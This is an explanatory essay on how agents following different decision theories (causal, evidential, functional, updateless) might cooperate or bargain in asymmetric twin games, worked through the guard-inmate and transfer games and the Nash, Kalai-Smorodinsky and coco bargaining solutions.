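# Negotiation between agents with different decision theories in asymmetric twin games

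## What is an asymmetric twin game?

An asymmetric twin game is a game between two agents who reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, although neither choice causally affects the other. The agents also have different payoffs, available actions, or roles. The subject draws on both game theory and decision theory. Most of the literature concerns the symmetric case, where similar reasoners can arguably cooperate in a game where standard game theory rules out cooperation. Asymmetry makes cooperation harder because "I will do whatever my twin does" may not specify an action.

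### The prisoner's dilemma

Two prisoners sit in separate cells, and each can confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

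Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". Each prisoner does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so defection dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet both prisoners would prefer mutual cooperation. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal.

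The dilemma doesn't depend on the prison setting. The encyclopedia gives a second example, in which Bill has a blue cap, Rose has a red one, and each prefers the other's colour. Each would most like to have both caps, and each must decide whether to hand over their own (cooperate) or keep it (defect). In this version, the dilemma is an ordinary trade with nobody to enforce it.

### Playing against a twin

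*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) has an agent play this game with a psychological twin. Both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations, but they choose in separate rooms and cannot communicate. The table lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
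| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

What the agent should do depends on which decision theory is right, and four of them matter here.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Her act cannot affect what her twin does in the other room, so she uses the same probability *p* that the twin cooperates when she evaluates each option. Cooperating has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she defects. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, she maximises E(V | do(act = *a*)), where V is her payoff and "do" is an operation from Judea Pearl's work on causality that sets the act directly, recomputes everything the act causes, and leaves everything else unchanged. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

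Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces the intervention with an ordinary conditional probability. The agent maximises E(V | act = *a*), the payoff she should expect on learning that she had done *a*. Suppose she thinks the twin will match her choice with probability *q*, whichever choice she makes. Cooperating is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth $1,001,000 minus *q* × $1,000,000. At *q* = 0.99, cooperating is worth $990,000 and defecting is worth $11,000. She cooperates whenever *q* is above 0.5005, so at these stakes a very slight correlation is enough.

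Functional decision theory (FDT) also leads to cooperation, but by something closer to the CDT method. The agent asks which output of her decision procedure would be best, given that the same procedure is running in both rooms, so she maximises E(V | do(output of my decision function = *a*)). Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a predictor who has an accurate model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. Twins who run the same procedure are linked in the same way. Statistical correlation alone does not count as such a link. If a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, an FDT agent smokes, since the lesion is not computing her decision, while an EDT agent (on the standard reading) abstains. FDT's weakness is that applying it requires knowing what depends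 on the function's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe working this out from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent follows the policy, a map from observations to acts, that looked best before it observed anything. In the standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads the predictor asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. CDT and EDT agents who have seen heads keep their money, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, though both would have liked to commit to paying before the toss. The UDT agent pays because, before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). In the twin prisoner's dilemma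 there is nothing to observe, so a policy is just a single act, and the UDT agent cooperates as long as it expects its twin's choice to match its own.

EDT, FDT and UDT, together called "noncausal decision theories" here, can all take into account links between choices that are not causal. Defenders of CDT reply that the twin's choice is already fixed, and that defecting pays $1,000 more either way. Philosophers have not settled this dispute. Even if the noncausal side is right about twins, it doesn't follow that twins in an asymmetric game know what to do. The reason is easiest to see in an older argument for cooperation.

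### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a letter he sent to twenty friends, asking each to reply with C or D. Each reply would count as a move against each of the other nineteen friends. If both players in a pair sent C, they would get $3 each, and if both sent D, they would get $1 each. If one sent D and the other C, the one who sent D would get $5 and the other nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 in total if everybody sent C, and $19 if everybody sent D.

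Hofstadter argues for C on the grounds that if reasoning leads one player to an answer, it leads everyone who faces the same problem to the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. All the players will therefore send the same letter, and they should send C because each gets $57 if everyone sends C and $19 if everyone sends D. He calls players superrational if they reason this way, expect one another to do so, expect one another to expect it, and so on.

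Fourteen of his friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Several defectors gave the dominance argument almost word for word, and some of the cooperators had reasons of their own. One didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector. The results suggest that being clever, and knowing that the others are clever too, is not enough to make people twins. They don't refute the argument for cooperating, which is about players who all accept it.

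The argument relies on symmetry twice. First, symmetry links the players' choices, because players who face the same problem reach the same answer. Second, it lets them agree on an outcome. When everyone acts alike in a symmetric game, everyone gets the same payoff, so the players all rank these uniform outcomes in the same order. The second use is easy to miss because it takes only one line in the prisoner's dilemma.

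Superrational reasoning works even when the players would all lose by acting the same way. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people can each claim a billion dollars by telegram, but the prize is paid only if exactly one of them writes. Nobody wins if they all write or if none of them do. Superrational players therefore each roll a twenty-sided die and write only if a particular face comes up, which gives each of them a chance of winning of a little under 2%. They can agree on the die without talking, because any probability of writing that they all share gives each of them the same chance of winning.

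### Four ways to lose the symmetry

Unequal payoffs change the twin game less than other asymmetries do. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth twice as much to Alice as to Bob. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma as long as each of them ranks the four outcomes in the usual order. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, checking this doesn't require comparing Alice's payoffs with Bob's. The twin argument also still applies, because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

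Problems arise when there is more than one way to cooperate. This can happen even with two acts each, if the temptation to defect is large. Suppose two cooperators get $3 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a lone defector gets $10 while the cooperator gets nothing. If the players could use a shared coin to decide which of them defects, they would average $5 each with a fair coin, or $6 and $4 with a coin weighted 60 to 40. Both arrangements beat mutual cooperation for both players. The fair coin stands out when the payoffs are identical, but it may not when they differ, and each player has a favourite weighting.

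The players may also have different acts available. If Alice can only pay or not pay, while Bob can send any sum he likes, then no act of Bob's is the same as Alice's paying. Their choices may still be linked. Dai's original proposal already allowed for looser connections than identity, such as a program that always returns the first bit of another program's output. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden looks for an "analogous action" at a more abstract level by counting "decide using this procedure" as an act. The procedure is to look for a joint plan that everyone involved expects to gain from, and then to carry out one's own part of it. Alice and Bob can both choose this procedure, but it has to include a rule for choosing among joint plans, and they may want different rules.

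A third kind of asymmetry is in the roles. Two copies of one program can know that they are in different positions, as when one is told that it is a guard and the other that it is an inmate. They run the same function on different inputs, so their outputs may differ. LessWrong's account of UDT gives a small example of how this can cause problems. An agent sees how a coin landed and then chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. An early version of UDT, which optimised each choice separately, could settle on $10 if it expected that it would have chosen $10 in the other case. The repaired version chooses a whole policy at once and always takes $20. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred form of FDT also chooses among policies, and that this matters in some games with several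 agents.

Finally, the players may follow different decision theories. A CDT agent and an EDT agent could have the same payoffs, acts and information and still choose differently in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Even players who nominally follow the same theory may differ. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* observes that real agents only approximate their theory, so two FDT agents would run similar but not identical algorithms. An agent who imagines intervening on the output of her own algorithm then has no guarantee that the other algorithm's output changes too. The essay concludes that this version of FDT or UDT does not ensure mutual cooperation, whereas a version built on conditional probabilities does.

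### The transfer game

The running example will be a small game from Finnveden that has most of these features. Finnveden's essay is about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that agents too far apart to interact might still do each other favours because their decisions are correlated. It begins with a symmetric game in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. If both pay, each ends up $2 ahead, and a pair of good enough twins will pay.

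In this version, Alice and Bob have different options. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5. Bob can send Alice any sum, *x*. Each must choose before seeing what the other has done. The table lists Alice's result first.

| | Bob sends *x* | Bob sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice pays $1** | *x* − 1, 5 − *x* | −1, 5 |
| **Alice keeps her $1** | *x*, −*x* | 0, 0 |

If Alice and Bob are both CDT agents, neither sends anything and both get zero. Whatever the other does, Alice is $1 better off keeping her dollar, and Bob is *x* better off sending nothing. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and letting them talk first would not change this, because promises don't affect the payoffs.

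If Alice pays and Bob sends *x*, Alice gains as long as *x* is more than $1, and Bob gains as long as it is less than $5, so any sum in between leaves both better off than the CDT agents. Their gains always add up to $4, so raising *x* by a dollar moves a dollar from Bob to Alice, and every one of these deals is Pareto-optimal. They gain $2 each at *x* = $3, while at *x* = $1.50 Alice gains 50 cents and Bob gains $3.50.

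Hofstadter's second step can't be applied here because the players rank the values of *x* between $1 and $5 in opposite orders. Alice wants *x* as high as possible, and Bob wants it as low as possible. Suppose they are such close twins that each is certain the other will arrive at the same plan. That plan could still be "Alice pays and Bob sends $2" or "Alice pays and Bob sends $4", because being twins doesn't determine which plan they will agree on.

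Economists have formal rules, called bargaining solutions, for picking one division out of such a range, but they normally assume that the parties will carry out whatever they agree. In the transfer game, nobody enforces the agreement. Alice must pay her dollar before she knows whether she will receive *x*, and Bob must send *x* without knowing whether she has paid. The question is which *x*, if any, they would settle on.

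## Are twins in different roles still twins?

The argument for cooperating with a twin started from two agents who face the same problem. Alice and Bob face different problems, so their choices may not be linked, and we need to check this before asking which *x* they would settle on. The essay *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* examines this question with a game in which the players differ in almost nothing but their roles.

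### The guard-inmate game

A deterministic agent always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose such an agent is cloned, and a random draw makes one copy the guard and the other the inmate. Each copy learns its role, and the two then play a prisoner's dilemma without communicating. The table lists the inmate's payoff first.

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
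| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard always gets one point more than the inmate would get in its place. Otherwise the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Either player gains 2 points by defecting if the other cooperates, and 4 points if the other defects. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both prefer to mutual defection, so the copies don't have to choose between rival deals.

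One would expect a pair of clones to manage this, but the formula in the FDT paper leads them to defect. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent choose the act *a* that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)),

where P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and *x* is what the agent has observed. The observation is part of the variable on which the agent intervenes. A guard therefore intervenes on the function's output for the input "guard", while its twin's move comes from the output for the input "inmate". The essay's graph has no arrow from either output to the other, because a function can return "cooperate" for one input and "defect" for another.

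The guard then treats the inmate's move as fixed. If it thinks the inmate will cooperate with probability *p*, it expects 8*p* − 4 from cooperating and 6*p* from defecting. Defecting is better by 4 − 2*p*, which is at least 2 points. Defecting is better for the inmate by the same margin, so both defect. The guard gets 0 instead of 4, and the inmate gets −1 instead of 3.

Both outputs presumably come from some common computation, but adding it to the graph doesn't help, because the "do" operation cuts every arrow leading into the variable it sets. The change the guard imagines therefore can't reach the inmate through the common computation. Ordinary conditioning leaves those arrows in place. An EDT guard who expects the inmate to match its choice with probability *q* compares 8*q* − 4 with 6 − 6*q*, and cooperates if *q* is above 5/7. An EDT inmate has the same threshold.

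The essay's title refers to a further complaint. An agent who knew this game was coming would not want to follow FDT in it, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves criticize CDT because CDT agents would choose to stop using it.

Some functions return different acts for the two roles, but it is less clear that this one could, so the missing arrow is questionable. Adding a point to every payoff never changes which option has the highest expected value, so the guard and the inmate face the same decision under different names. An agent that noticed this could conclude that the two outputs must match, give them a single node in its graph, and cooperate. Whether FDT fails here therefore depends on how the agent draws the graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general procedure for drawing it. This argument doesn't apply to the transfer game, because renaming the options can't turn "pay $1 or keep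 it" into "send any sum".

### Choosing a policy before learning the role

A more general solution is for the agent to choose a policy for both roles before the draw. It has an equal chance of getting each role and four deterministic policies to choose from. Both copies will follow whichever policy it picks.

| Policy | Payoff as inmate | Payoff as guard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
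| Cooperate only as inmate | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as guard | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Defect in both roles | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Cooperating in both roles is easily the best option. A commenter on the essay pointed to the footnote about the policy version of FDT, and the essay's author accepted the correction. In that version, the agent intervenes on a node for the whole policy, which is upstream of both the guard's decision and the inmate's. The complaint therefore applies to the formula in the paper but not to the version that Yudkowsky and Soares favour.

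UDT went through the same repair. Originally, an agent that observed *o* picked the act *a* with the highest E(U | choice(*o*) = *a*), where U is its utility and the expectation uses its beliefs from before it observed anything. The repaired version picks the policy π with the highest E(U | policy = π). In a passage that a commenter quotes under *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, Dai recalls assuming that choosing the best act for each observation would somehow result in the best overall policy, until an apparent counterexample turned up.

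In the guard-inmate game, switching from defection to cooperation in one role raises the average payoff over both roles by 1 or 3 points, depending on what the agent does in the other role. So an agent that chose its move as guard separately, but scored that move by the average over both roles, would cooperate without considering whole policies. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* says that it lets FDT assess outcomes from before the observation, but its argument for defection works only if the guard counts the guard's payoff alone. The clones seem to do badly in this game less because they choose separately than because they stop caring about the other role once they know their own.

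An agent needs to choose a whole policy, with an act for each role, when the best act in one role depends on the act in the other. Suppose two copies, labelled 1 and 2, win a prize only if they press different buttons. Doing the same as one's twin fails here, and an agent that considers one label at a time cannot decide which copy should press which button. The policy "press left if labelled 1 and right if labelled 2" solves the problem.

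*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* explains the general case by treating the agent's versions in different situations as players in one large game. They share a utility function, but the game can still have Nash equilibria worse than the best outcome. In the earlier coin example with the choice between $10 and $20, taking $10 in both cases is such an equilibrium, because changing only one choice would earn nothing.

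### When a policy can replace a bargain

An agent that chooses before it knows its role has no one to bargain with. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* compares choosing this way to the thought experiments of the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, who asked what people would choose if they didn't know what position they would have in society.

In the transfer game, suppose one agent has an even chance of becoming Alice or Bob. The policy "pay as Alice, send *x* as Bob" is then worth ½(*x* − 1) + ½(5 − *x*), which is $2 whatever *x* is. If the agent wouldn't pay as Alice, its policy is worth nothing on average, so it prefers to pay. It doesn't care how much it sends as Bob, because it would gain the same amount as Alice. If it dislikes risk, it will choose *x* = $3, which gives it $2 in either role.

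This depends on the odds. If the agent thinks it has a 60% chance of becoming Alice, the policy is worth $1.40 plus 20 cents for every dollar that Bob sends. The agent then wants *x* to be as large as possible, even above $5, where Bob would be better off with no deal. Two agents who started with different odds would choose different policies, so they would again have to bargain.

It also depends on the agent having one set of values. We can average Alice's dollars with Bob's because a single agent would enjoy either. If Alice wants to protect whales and Bob wants to restore cathedrals, averaging their gains requires an exchange rate between whales and cathedrals. A rate that favours whales will favour deals in which Bob gives more, so Alice and Bob will disagree about the rate just as they disagreed about the deal.

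Choosing policies doesn't help agents who have always known their roles, either. Suppose the guard was certain of its role before it observed anything. It scores policies by the guard's payoff, so it prefers the one in which only the inmate cooperates, worth 6 points. An inmate equally certain of its role prefers the policy in which only the guard cooperates, worth 5. Each carries out its part of the policy it prefers, so both defect.

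A UDT agent that learned its role only after the cloning would still cooperate, because it keeps scoring policies by its earlier beliefs. An agent built as a guard never had beliefs from before it knew its role, so it lacks this reason to cooperate unless it gives some weight to the possibility that it could have been the inmate. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* notes, in a related case, that agents may not give that possibility enough weight. Alice and Bob are in much the same position if they have separate values and have always known who they are. They still need both a link between their choices and a way to pick *x*.

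### How close a copy?

The clones in these games run exactly the same program. Real agents only approximate their decision theory, partly because choosing a whole policy takes so much computation. With two possible acts, there are four policies for two roles, but 2^100 (about 10^30) for a hundred possible situations.

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), FDT prescribes cooperation between two agents who know they both follow FDT. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* disputes this for agents that only approximate FDT. It also objects to a passage in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Ben Levinstein and Soares, in which the agent cooperates with a twin running "a close approximation" of her algorithm. The passage doesn't explain why a close approximation would be enough.

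In the essay's model, the ideal version of the theory is a common cause of what both agents do. Each agent's approximation gives the ideal answer with some probability, which might depend on the agent's computing power, and the two agents' errors are independent. An agent who intervenes on the output of her own approximation breaks its causal link to the ideal theory, so the other agent's choice doesn't change and defection dominates. An agent who conditions on her own output learns something about the ideal answer, and therefore about the other agent's choice.

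An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose both players have the inmate's payoffs and initially think the ideal answer is equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect". If each approximation is right 90% of the time, the two agree 82% of the time. The conditioning agent then expects 1.56 points from cooperating and 0.08 from defecting, so she cooperates. If each is right only 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time. She then expects 0.44 points from cooperating and 0.92 from defecting, so she defects. The intervening agent defects in both cases.

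An intervening agent might still hope that her twin happens to run exactly the same approximation. In the million-dollar dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a chance of just over one in a thousand would justify cooperating. With the inmate's payoffs, the chance would have to exceed a threshold between a third and a half, depending on how likely a non-identical twin is to cooperate. According to the essay, such hopes are misplaced because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, and the slightest difference breaks the link between the twins' choices. That conclusion may be too strong, because agents could favour a few obvious methods. But agents with different amounts of computing power would have little reason to choose the same one.

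The essay also considers agents that act as if they were running the ideal theory. This fails because each agent expects the other to pretend too, and therefore to cooperate, so each defects to try to exploit the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer. In their comparison with calculators, the two machines can differ in design, and an occasional error weakens the link between their outputs without removing it. If near-copies likewise run one function with some noise added, intervening on that function usually changes both choices. If they run different functions, intervening on one changes only one choice. The dispute is over which description is right, and nobody has a good test for that. A commenter on the essay argues that the nodes in such a graph are practical modelling choices, which different agents may reasonably make differently. This would let similar agents share a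 node, but they would still need a way to judge when they are similar enough.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full specification of FDT would need a theory of "algorithmic similarity". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the more basic objection that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out how probable each outcome would be if a mathematical function returned something other than its actual output.

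People sympathetic to FDT disagree about this even in simple cases. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a defence of FDT, discusses a driver who will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller seems likely to pay later. The commenter argues that an FDT traveller wouldn't pay, because a driver who reads faces is not running the traveller's algorithm. The author suggests that one human may be a good enough predictor of another.

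Switching to conditional probabilities raises problems too. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT in a footnote, but they lack a definition of conditional probability that works for false logical statements. An agent whose function returns "cooperate" would need one to condition on the function returning "defect". The correlation between the agents may also be too weak to support cooperation. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* grants that even the conditional version may not lead to cooperation if two developers start their AIs from slightly different principles and the AIs then develop separately. According to the paper, asymmetric games are likely to make cooperation harder for both versions.

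### What the players have to believe

Alice can't observe whether her choice is linked to Bob's, so she has to judge how likely a link is. On one proposal, she should believe their decisions are linked only if she thinks they have compatible decision theories, form beliefs in linked ways, and have seen compatible evidence about both. Each also has to know that the other knows this, and so on. Even then, she will cooperate only if her decision theory gives weight to the link. For instance, two CDT clones defect even though their decisions are linked.

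The requirement that twins form their beliefs in the same way is the most doubtful. Suppose Alice and Bob arrive at the same beliefs in completely different ways. They use the same decision procedure, and each correctly believes that they share both the procedure and the beliefs. If the procedure is EDT or FDT, it seems they should cooperate, and it is hard to see why it would matter how they formed their beliefs.

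A defender of the requirement can reply that believing in a link doesn't create one. Bob might be a program that always cooperates. If Alice mistakes him for a twin and cooperates, she misses the extra points she would have got by defecting. This example shows that Alice can be wrong about the link, but it doesn't refute the objection, in which her belief was true. What she should do depends on what she believes about Bob now. How he came to his beliefs matters as evidence, since two agents who reason in unrelated ways will seldom end up with the same beliefs.

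In an asymmetric game, the guard and the inmate have learned different things, so for their evidence to be compatible, each must be able to work out what the other will conclude from the other's position. In the transfer game, Alice would have to work out which *x* Bob thinks she expects.

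## What would they agree to if the deal were enforced?

Alice and Bob wouldn't have to guess each other's plans if they could talk, and they wouldn't have to be twins if somebody enforced whatever they agreed. Bargaining theory usually assumes both. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, uses the word "cooperative" for situations in which two people can discuss what to do and settle on a joint plan, and he assumes that the agreement is enforceable. (This is the John Nash of the Nash equilibrium.)

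### What a contract changes

Suppose Alice and Bob give their money to an escrow agent, who passes it on only if both of them sign a contract for a particular *x*. If Bob signs, Alice's signature causes her to gain *x* − 1 dollars, and if he doesn't, it makes no difference. A CDT agent in her position will therefore sign for any *x* above 1, provided she would get nothing without a deal. An EDT agent will sign too, because she expects more money on learning that she has signed. FDT and UDT normally give the same answer. A UDT agent might turn down a low offer if a policy of doing so would lead Bob to make better ones, but she would still prefer the low offer to no deal.

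A contract can even lead selfish players who ignore any link between their choices to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Attanasi, García Gallego and colleagues (2011), in *An Experiment on Prisoner's Dilemma with Confirmed Proposals*, prove this for a particular bargaining procedure. One player proposes an act for itself, and the other replies with its own. The proposer can then confirm the pair, which binds both players, or let the bargaining continue with the roles swapped. Mutual defection pays 10 each, mutual cooperation pays 15 each, and a lone cooperator gets 5. Nobody agrees to be the lone cooperator, because either player can get at least 10 by proposing to defect when its turn comes. If both players expected to end up at mutual defection, the proposer could offer to cooperate instead. The other player would then do best to cooperate too, because the proposer would refuse to confirm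 if it defected. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium outcome. If the same player always has the power to confirm, mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium outcome but not the only one.

Those players have nothing to bargain over, because only one of the four possible contracts beats mutual defection for both of them. In the transfer game, every *x* between $1 and $5 beats mutual defection for both players, so they can bargain over its value.

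### The feasible set and the disagreement point

Bargaining theorists describe a negotiation by its feasible set and its disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs the parties could reach by agreement, including agreements to hold a lottery. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get if they don't agree. According to *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008), most of the field treats two negotiations as the same problem if they match in both respects. The parties' decision theories can therefore affect the outcome only by changing the feasible set or the disagreement point.

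In the transfer game, Alice's and Bob's gains add up to $4 if Alice pays and to zero if she doesn't, and a lottery between the two can give any expected total in between. If we assume for now that both get nothing without a deal, the deals that neither would refuse form a triangle on a graph of Alice's gain against Bob's, with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The Pareto-optimal deals lie along its longest side, which runs from *x* = $1 to *x* = $5.

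A bargaining solution picks one point from the feasible set. Kıbrıs notes that it can be read either as a prediction of what negotiators will do or as advice to an arbitrator.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, doesn't model the haggling itself. He sets out conditions that a reasonable rule should meet, and then shows that only one rule meets them all. In modern terms there are four:

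- The chosen deal is Pareto-optimal.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same payoff (symmetry).
- Measuring one party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the deal (scale invariance).
- If some deals become unavailable but the chosen one is still there, the parties still choose it (contraction independence, or "independence of irrelevant alternatives").

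Write *a* and *b* for Alice's and Bob's payoffs from a deal, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ for their payoffs without one. Among the deals that leave neither party worse off than having no deal, the Nash bargaining solution picks the one that maximises

(*a* − *a*₀) × (*b* − *b*₀).

To prove this, we can choose units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the highest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair of payoffs can then add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that pair and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line *a* + *b* = 2. In the larger set, (1, 1) is the only point that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality. Since (1, 1) is also in the original set, it is the solution there too, by contraction independence.

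In the transfer game the product is (*x* − 1)(5 − *x*). It is 3 at *x* = $2 and at *x* = $4, and it peaks at 4 when *x* = $3, where Alice and Bob gain $2 each. Nash notes that the gains are equal whenever the parties can pay each other in money and their utility is roughly linear in it.

Scale invariance removes one problem from the previous section, where Alice wanted to protect whales and Bob wanted to restore cathedrals. Multiplying all of Bob's gains by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the same deal still has the largest product, and we don't need an exchange rate between Alice's gains and Bob's. We would need one to split the gains equally, which economists call the egalitarian solution. An equal split also gives *x* = $3 here, but only because we count both gains in dollars. If we counted Bob's in 50-cent pieces, equal gains would require *x* − 1 = 2(5 − *x*), and *x* would be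 $3.67.

The Nash solution does depend on how the parties feel about risk, because utility in this theory describes a person's choices among lotteries. Suppose that Alice is risk-averse and her utility is the square root of her gain, while Bob's utility is simply his gain. The product is then highest at *x* = $2.33, so Alice gains $1.33 and Bob gains $2.67. In general, people do better under this solution when their opponent is risk-averse, which gives the opponent a reason to lie. Kıbrıs reports that when parties can misstate their attitude to risk, each does best to act as little risk-averse as possible, and that if they are dividing a single good they end up splitting it equally. In the transfer game, an equal split would bring them back to *x* = $3.

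The symmetry condition rules out a lopsided split. Nash justifies it by assuming that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining, which should fit twins at least as well as any other pair. Without symmetry, the remaining conditions also allow rules that give one party more weight. If Alice had 60% of the weight, she would get 60% of the $4, and *x* would be $3.40.

Some models of haggling also support the Nash solution. In the best-known one, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the parties take turns to make offers, and there is some chance that talks break down after each rejection. If the chance is 10% and Alice makes the first offer, she proposes a deal that gives her $2.11, and Bob accepts at once. If it is 1%, she gets $2.01. As the chance approaches zero, the deal approaches the Nash solution. But in the model's equilibrium, each party treats the other's strategy as fixed. Twins who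 think that their strategies are linked wouldn't do this, so it's less clear that the result applies to them.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's conditions. Suppose Bob's bank won't let him send more than $3. The Nash solution is still *x* = $3, even though the limit rules out all the deals Alice liked best.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces this condition with another, usually called individual monotonicity. If new deals become possible and the other party's best attainable payoff stays the same, you should not end up with less. The Nash solution violates this. Suppose two people can have 100 and 0, 0 and 100, or 75 each, or any lottery among these. The Nash solution gives them 75 each. Now add a deal worth 100 to the first person and 70 to the second. Each person's best possible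 payoff is still 100, but the Nash solution moves to the new deal, and the second person drops from 75 to 70.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both of them 77. It starts from the best payoff each party could get from any deal that the other wouldn't refuse. If those payoffs are *a*ₘₐₓ and *b*ₘₐₓ, it picks the Pareto-optimal deal at which

(*a* − *a*₀) / (*a*ₘₐₓ − *a*₀) = (*b* − *b*₀) / (*b*ₘₐₓ − *b*₀).

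Each party therefore gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. In the transfer game that maximum is $4 for both, so each gets half of it and *x* is $3 again. With the bank's limit, Alice can gain at most $2.40, from a contract under which Bob always sends $3 and she pays with a 60% chance. Bob can still gain up to $4, so the solution falls to *x* = $2.50.

The condition "that the other wouldn't refuse" matters. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies bargaining theory to agents who can only imagine bargaining with each other. It defines the solution using each agent's best payoff from any feasible deal, including deals the other would refuse. Suppose Bob has $10. Alice's best outcome is to take all of it and keep her dollar, while Bob's is to get $5 for nothing. Under this definition, she gets two thirds of the $4, and *x* is $3.67. It seems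 odd that Bob should pay more because of a deal he would refuse.

Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because of a case with three agents, two of whom want the same thing. When they divide a surplus, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half of it to the shared goal, as if only one agent wanted it. The Nash solution gives the shared goal two thirds. The Nash split seems fairer when the agents are separate people, but it would also let an agent improve its position by making a copy of itself.

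The rules give the same answer in the transfer game because we assumed that both players value each dollar equally. When Alice is risk-averse in the way described above, the Nash solution is *x* = $2.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is $2.53. Alice and Bob could therefore agree to use an impartial rule but disagree about which one.

### The coco value

Both solutions take the feasible set and the disagreement point as given. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) start from the game itself. They split it into a part where the players' interests coincide and a part where they are opposed, solve each, and add the results to get the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

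Their main example has two hot-dog vendors, whom we'll call Dora and Ed. Each must set up at either the airport, where they can sell 40 hot dogs, or the beach, where they can sell 100. If they choose the same place, they split the sales there. Dora makes $2 per hot dog and Ed makes $1. In the table, the shared part is the average of their profits, and the opposed part is each vendor's profit minus that average. Dora's figure comes first.

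| Dora, Ed | Profits | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 40, 20 | 30, 30 | 10, −10 |
| Airport, beach | 80, 100 | 90, 90 | −10, 10 |
| Beach, airport | 200, 40 | 120, 120 | 80, −80 |
| Beach, beach | 100, 50 | 75, 75 | 25, −25 |

In the shared part, both do best when Dora goes to the beach and Ed goes to the airport, which gives each of them $120. The opposed part is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Dora does better at the beach wherever Ed goes, and Ed's best reply is to go there too, so Dora gains $25 and Ed loses $25. Adding the two parts gives $145 for Dora and $95 for Ed.

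Under this deal, Dora sells at the beach and makes $200, Ed sells at the airport and makes $40, and Dora pays Ed $55. They use the opposed part of the game only to calculate the payment, and don't actually play it. A payment of $80 would make their profits equal, but Dora pays $25 less because she would come out ahead if they competed.

Without a contract, both would go to the beach, since each sells more there whatever the other does. Dora would make $100 and Ed $50, so the deal gives each of them an extra $45. Ed ends up with far more than he earns at the airport because Dora pays him to stay away from the beach.

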